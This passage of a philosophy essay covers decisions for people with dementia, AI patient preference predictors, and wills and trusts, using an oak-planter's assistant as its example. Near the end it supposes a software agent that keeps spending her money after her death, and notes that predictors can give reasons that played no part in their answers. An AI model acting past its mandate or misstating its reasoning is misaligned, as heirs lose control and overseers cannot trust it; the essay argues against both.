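Agnieszka Jaworska offers a third view in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, where she denies that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having convictions and acting on them. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe in helping others but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska thinks the ability to value matters most, and that carers should work out how to act on the patient's values. On her view, if a woman once prized her independence above everything but now cares only about her family, her present values should guide her carers.

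On Jaworska's view, the assistant would need to know what the planter does with the saplings she pulls up. If she throws them on the grass, she may just like pulling things up. If she gives them to the children at the school, she may still value what the wood was for. In that case, the assistant could lock the gate and have someone pot up seedlings for her to give away.

Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska disagree about *p* in the formula U(*h*) = W + *p*·S(*h*). Dworkin would use the importance the wood had for the planter at 75. An assistant aiming at her projects would do the same if it treated her earlier commitments as binding. Dworkin thinks this is also better for her, because he judges her life as a whole. Dresser's view supports aiming at present well-being, so *p* matters little once the planter has forgotten the wood. Jaworska's view supports aiming at the planter's projects and values,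 but only those she still holds.

Some philosophers object to giving earlier values any authority. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting a patient's autonomy means honouring only the desires she has now. Others say that a decision can affect only her present and future, so her past interests are irrelevant. This argument is convincing for a comfort she used to enjoy, but less convincing for a wood, because its growth is still in the future.

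### Predicting what a patient would choose

The usual legal rule is to follow a patient's directive if there is one. Otherwise, whoever decides for her should try to make the choice she would have made, which lawyers call substituted judgment. They should fall back on her best interests only when nobody can work that out. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when an important decision was due. Many people never write a directive, and those who do often leave one too vague to use.

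Relatives are not very good at substituted judgment. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their surrogates guessed the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't help. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

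Shalowitz and his co-authors then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time despite having known the patients for years. These scenarios were probably easier than average.

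Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to improve on such rules with a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model of how treatment preferences vary with factors such as age, religion and education. Critics replied that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what people like her tend to want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend a more personal version. Developers would further train an existing language model on one person's emails, blog posts and health records, and on her answers to interviews and questionnaires, so that it becomes more likely to produce what she would write. If she lost the capacity to decide, her relatives and doctors could ask the model what she would want. Ideally she would have decided in advance which of her data it could use.

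Earp and colleagues haven't yet finished and tested a prototype. The closest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on data likely to be in health records, and a third on richer information about each person's preferences. All three were better than people's partners at predicting whether those people would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, though the best accuracy was only 70.6%.

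Language models have had mixed results on other kinds of choice. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and values about 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But in a consumer choice experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models built to imitate particular people predicted fewer than 60% of their choices. The models also failed to reproduce people's well-known tendency to choose an option more often when a similar but worse one is added.

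Nobody can test a predictor directly on the people who need it. Researchers can compare its predictions with what healthy people say they would want, or with what patients said shortly before they lost capacity. They could also ask patients who recover, but the illness may have changed those patients' minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, so even a perfect model of what someone wanted last year could be wrong about what she would want now.

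Training data can also make the predictions unfair. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), this reflects both mistrust of medicine and cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on such records could mistake a patient's fear of neglect for a wish for every possible treatment.

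Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for personalised predictors. If a patient's messages include her views on life support, her family can read them and will learn more than they would from a prediction, because they can see whether she was joking, whom she was writing to and how long ago. If she never wrote about it, the model relies on patterns from its general training, but its answer may still sound like her. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the messages and show the family the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and context.

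Earp and colleagues observe that a predictor could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient told someone whose father couldn't communicate after a stroke that he would never want to be kept alive like that. But a fine-tuned model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction, so the family would have to check the email anyway. Marchegiani's proposal is better when such evidence exists. Otherwise, a prediction based on similar people may still be better than a relative's guess, provided everyone knows that the prediction is based on other people.

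### Whether the predicted choice is the right target

Predicting a patient's choice, however accurately, is different from her making it. Funer and Hempeler take up Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's argument that a patient makes a choice by signing an advance directive, rather than merely providing evidence of what she would choose. They conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people plan ahead as into predicting what they would have said. Dworkin also requires an actual decision. On his view, a prediction may help show what is in a patient's best interests, but it can't exercise her autonomy for her.

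Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and intend their predictor for patients who have left no instructions. In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) suggests justifying such tools by other benefits, such as honouring what was distinctive about a patient or easing the burden on her relatives. This more modest defence doesn't require a prediction to substitute for consent.

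These predictors estimate what the patient would choose if she could understand her situation, so they aim at informed preferences. They don't distinguish a choice made for her own good from one made for a project. Suppose the planter always said she would refuse a long course of treatment, because she didn't want the money for the wood spent on nursing afterwards. Then a cousin leaves her enough for both. A model that had learned only that she would refuse would now give the wrong answer. It would need to have learned her reason to take the inheritance into account.

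In reply to a similar objection, Earp and colleagues say that a family can benefit from knowing whether their grandfather would want treatment without knowing why. That is true as long as his circumstances are the ones he had in mind, but his reasons are most useful when his circumstances are different.

Many people would welcome a patient preference predictor. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, report a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use one if a car accident left them unable to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom liked the idea. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided by the patient's best interests, so better accuracy would not have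 changed their minds.

### Agents, wills and trusts

A patient with dementia can still be comfortable or frightened, so whoever acts for her has to consider her well-being. After her death, only her wishes for the world remain, and the law treats those quite differently.

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. *Surrogate Decision Making* traces the legal idea that one person can decide for another to the English common law of agency. An agent's authority depends on the principal's consent, which she can normally withdraw, and the agent acts under her control. When she dies, she can no longer consent or control the agent, and her property passes to her estate, so the agent has nobody to act for. By the same reasoning, an agent's authority used to end when the principal lost her mental capacity, until legislatures created powers of attorney designed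 to continue after that loss.

A will takes effect when a person dies and her agency ends. It names executors, who collect her property, pay her debts and hand over what is left. But they usually finish within a few years, and an heir who receives a field outright can normally sell it, even if the will says she hoped the heir would keep it.

The planter could use a trust to keep a purpose going. She would transfer the field and some money to trustees, who would own them but have a legal duty to use them as the trust requires. Because the trustees act as owners and not as her agents, they don't need her continuing consent. The main arrangements in English law compare as follows.

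| Arrangement | If she loses capacity | When she dies | Who can hold it to account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power of attorney | Ends | Ends | Nobody needs to |
| Lasting power of attorney | Can continue | Ends | A public official and a court, while she lives |
| Will | Has no effect yet | Takes effect | The heirs and the courts |
| Private trust | Continues | Continues | The people it benefits |
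| Charitable trust | Continues | Continues | A regulator and the courts |

English courts generally refuse to enforce a private trust set up for a purpose rather than for people, partly because nobody could complain if the trustees ignored the purpose. They make small exceptions, such as for the care of a grave or a pet. A charitable trust can last indefinitely, but its purpose has to benefit the public. A wood that villagers can walk in, or one that protects rare wildlife, could qualify. A field of oaks kept only because the planter wanted it there probably couldn't, however much it had mattered to her. The law therefore gives a personal project lasting protection only if it benefits other people.

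When a charitable purpose becomes impossible, courts can redirect the money to something close to the original purpose, under a doctrine called *cy-près*. Francis Jackson of Boston left money to turn public opinion against slavery, but the United States abolished slavery before the courts had settled his will. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court allowed the money to go towards helping people who had been enslaved. If a disease killed every oak in the planter's field, a court could approve a beech wood on similar grounds. Her assistant's dated notes on why she wanted oaks would be useful evidence, but the court would decide.

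### What should happen to the wood

Suppose the planter dies at 85 without setting up a trust. Her software agent still has access to an account containing £30,000, and it still has a standing arrangement with a fencing contractor and an instruction to keep the wood going. Unless its designers planned for her death, it will go on ordering fence posts until the money runs out or somebody closes the account.

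Once she has died, an agent that aimed only at her experience would have nothing left to promote, but one that aimed at her projects, or at her preferences about complete futures, would still have a reason to look after the oaks. This holds whether or not the dead can benefit. She worked for ten years to grow the wood, and it will fail if deer get in next spring.

Promises may add to this reason. If a company took the planter's money and promised to look after her saplings for twenty years, it is still bound by that promise after she dies. Similarly, the family who promised to cremate a man and then buried him did wrong, even if they didn't harm him.

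Living people also have an interest in being able to rely on such arrangements. The scientist would be unlikely to enrol newborns in a seventy-year study if she expected her successors to drop it soon after she died. Even a hedonist can accept this, because confidence about the future makes long projects possible and comforts the people who work on them. But the argument supports arrangements that people can see and understand, such as trusts and contracts, not an agent that keeps spending because nobody has noticed.

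The reasons to stop grow stronger with time. While the planter was alive, the assistant could ask her when it was unsure, and she could correct its misunderstandings. Now its mistakes will last until someone else finds them. Even instructions that were right when she died can become outdated. If there is a 2% chance each year of a change that would have led her to revise them, the chance that no such change happens in fifty years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

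Other people's needs change too. The village may need houses, or the planter's niece may need money for her own care. The planter might have given up the field for either, but her agent can't learn from her choices whether she would have. A human trustee eventually retires, but software can enforce an instruction indefinitely at little cost, and thousands of such agents could tie up a lot of land. English law limits most private trusts to 125 years, partly so that the dead don't control property for ever. The same limit should apply to an agent that controls property through a password.

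So when the agent learns that the planter has died, it should stop spending, tell her executors about the account and the contractor, and warn them about the deer. If she wanted it to carry on, she should have set up a trust with human trustees who could use the software, overrule it and switch it off. She could also have specified a budget, what would count as a wood, when to review the plan and what to do with the money if the project failed. Her assistant should have suggested this when she was 75, and an assistant that aimed at her projects would have had the most reason to.

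Without a trust, the decision belongs to whoever inherits. If that is the niece and she wants to sell, the agent can show her what the planter wrote about the field and when, and mention any buyer who would keep the trees. It shouldn't hide the developer's offer, hold back the £30,000 or plead for the oaks as if it were her aunt.
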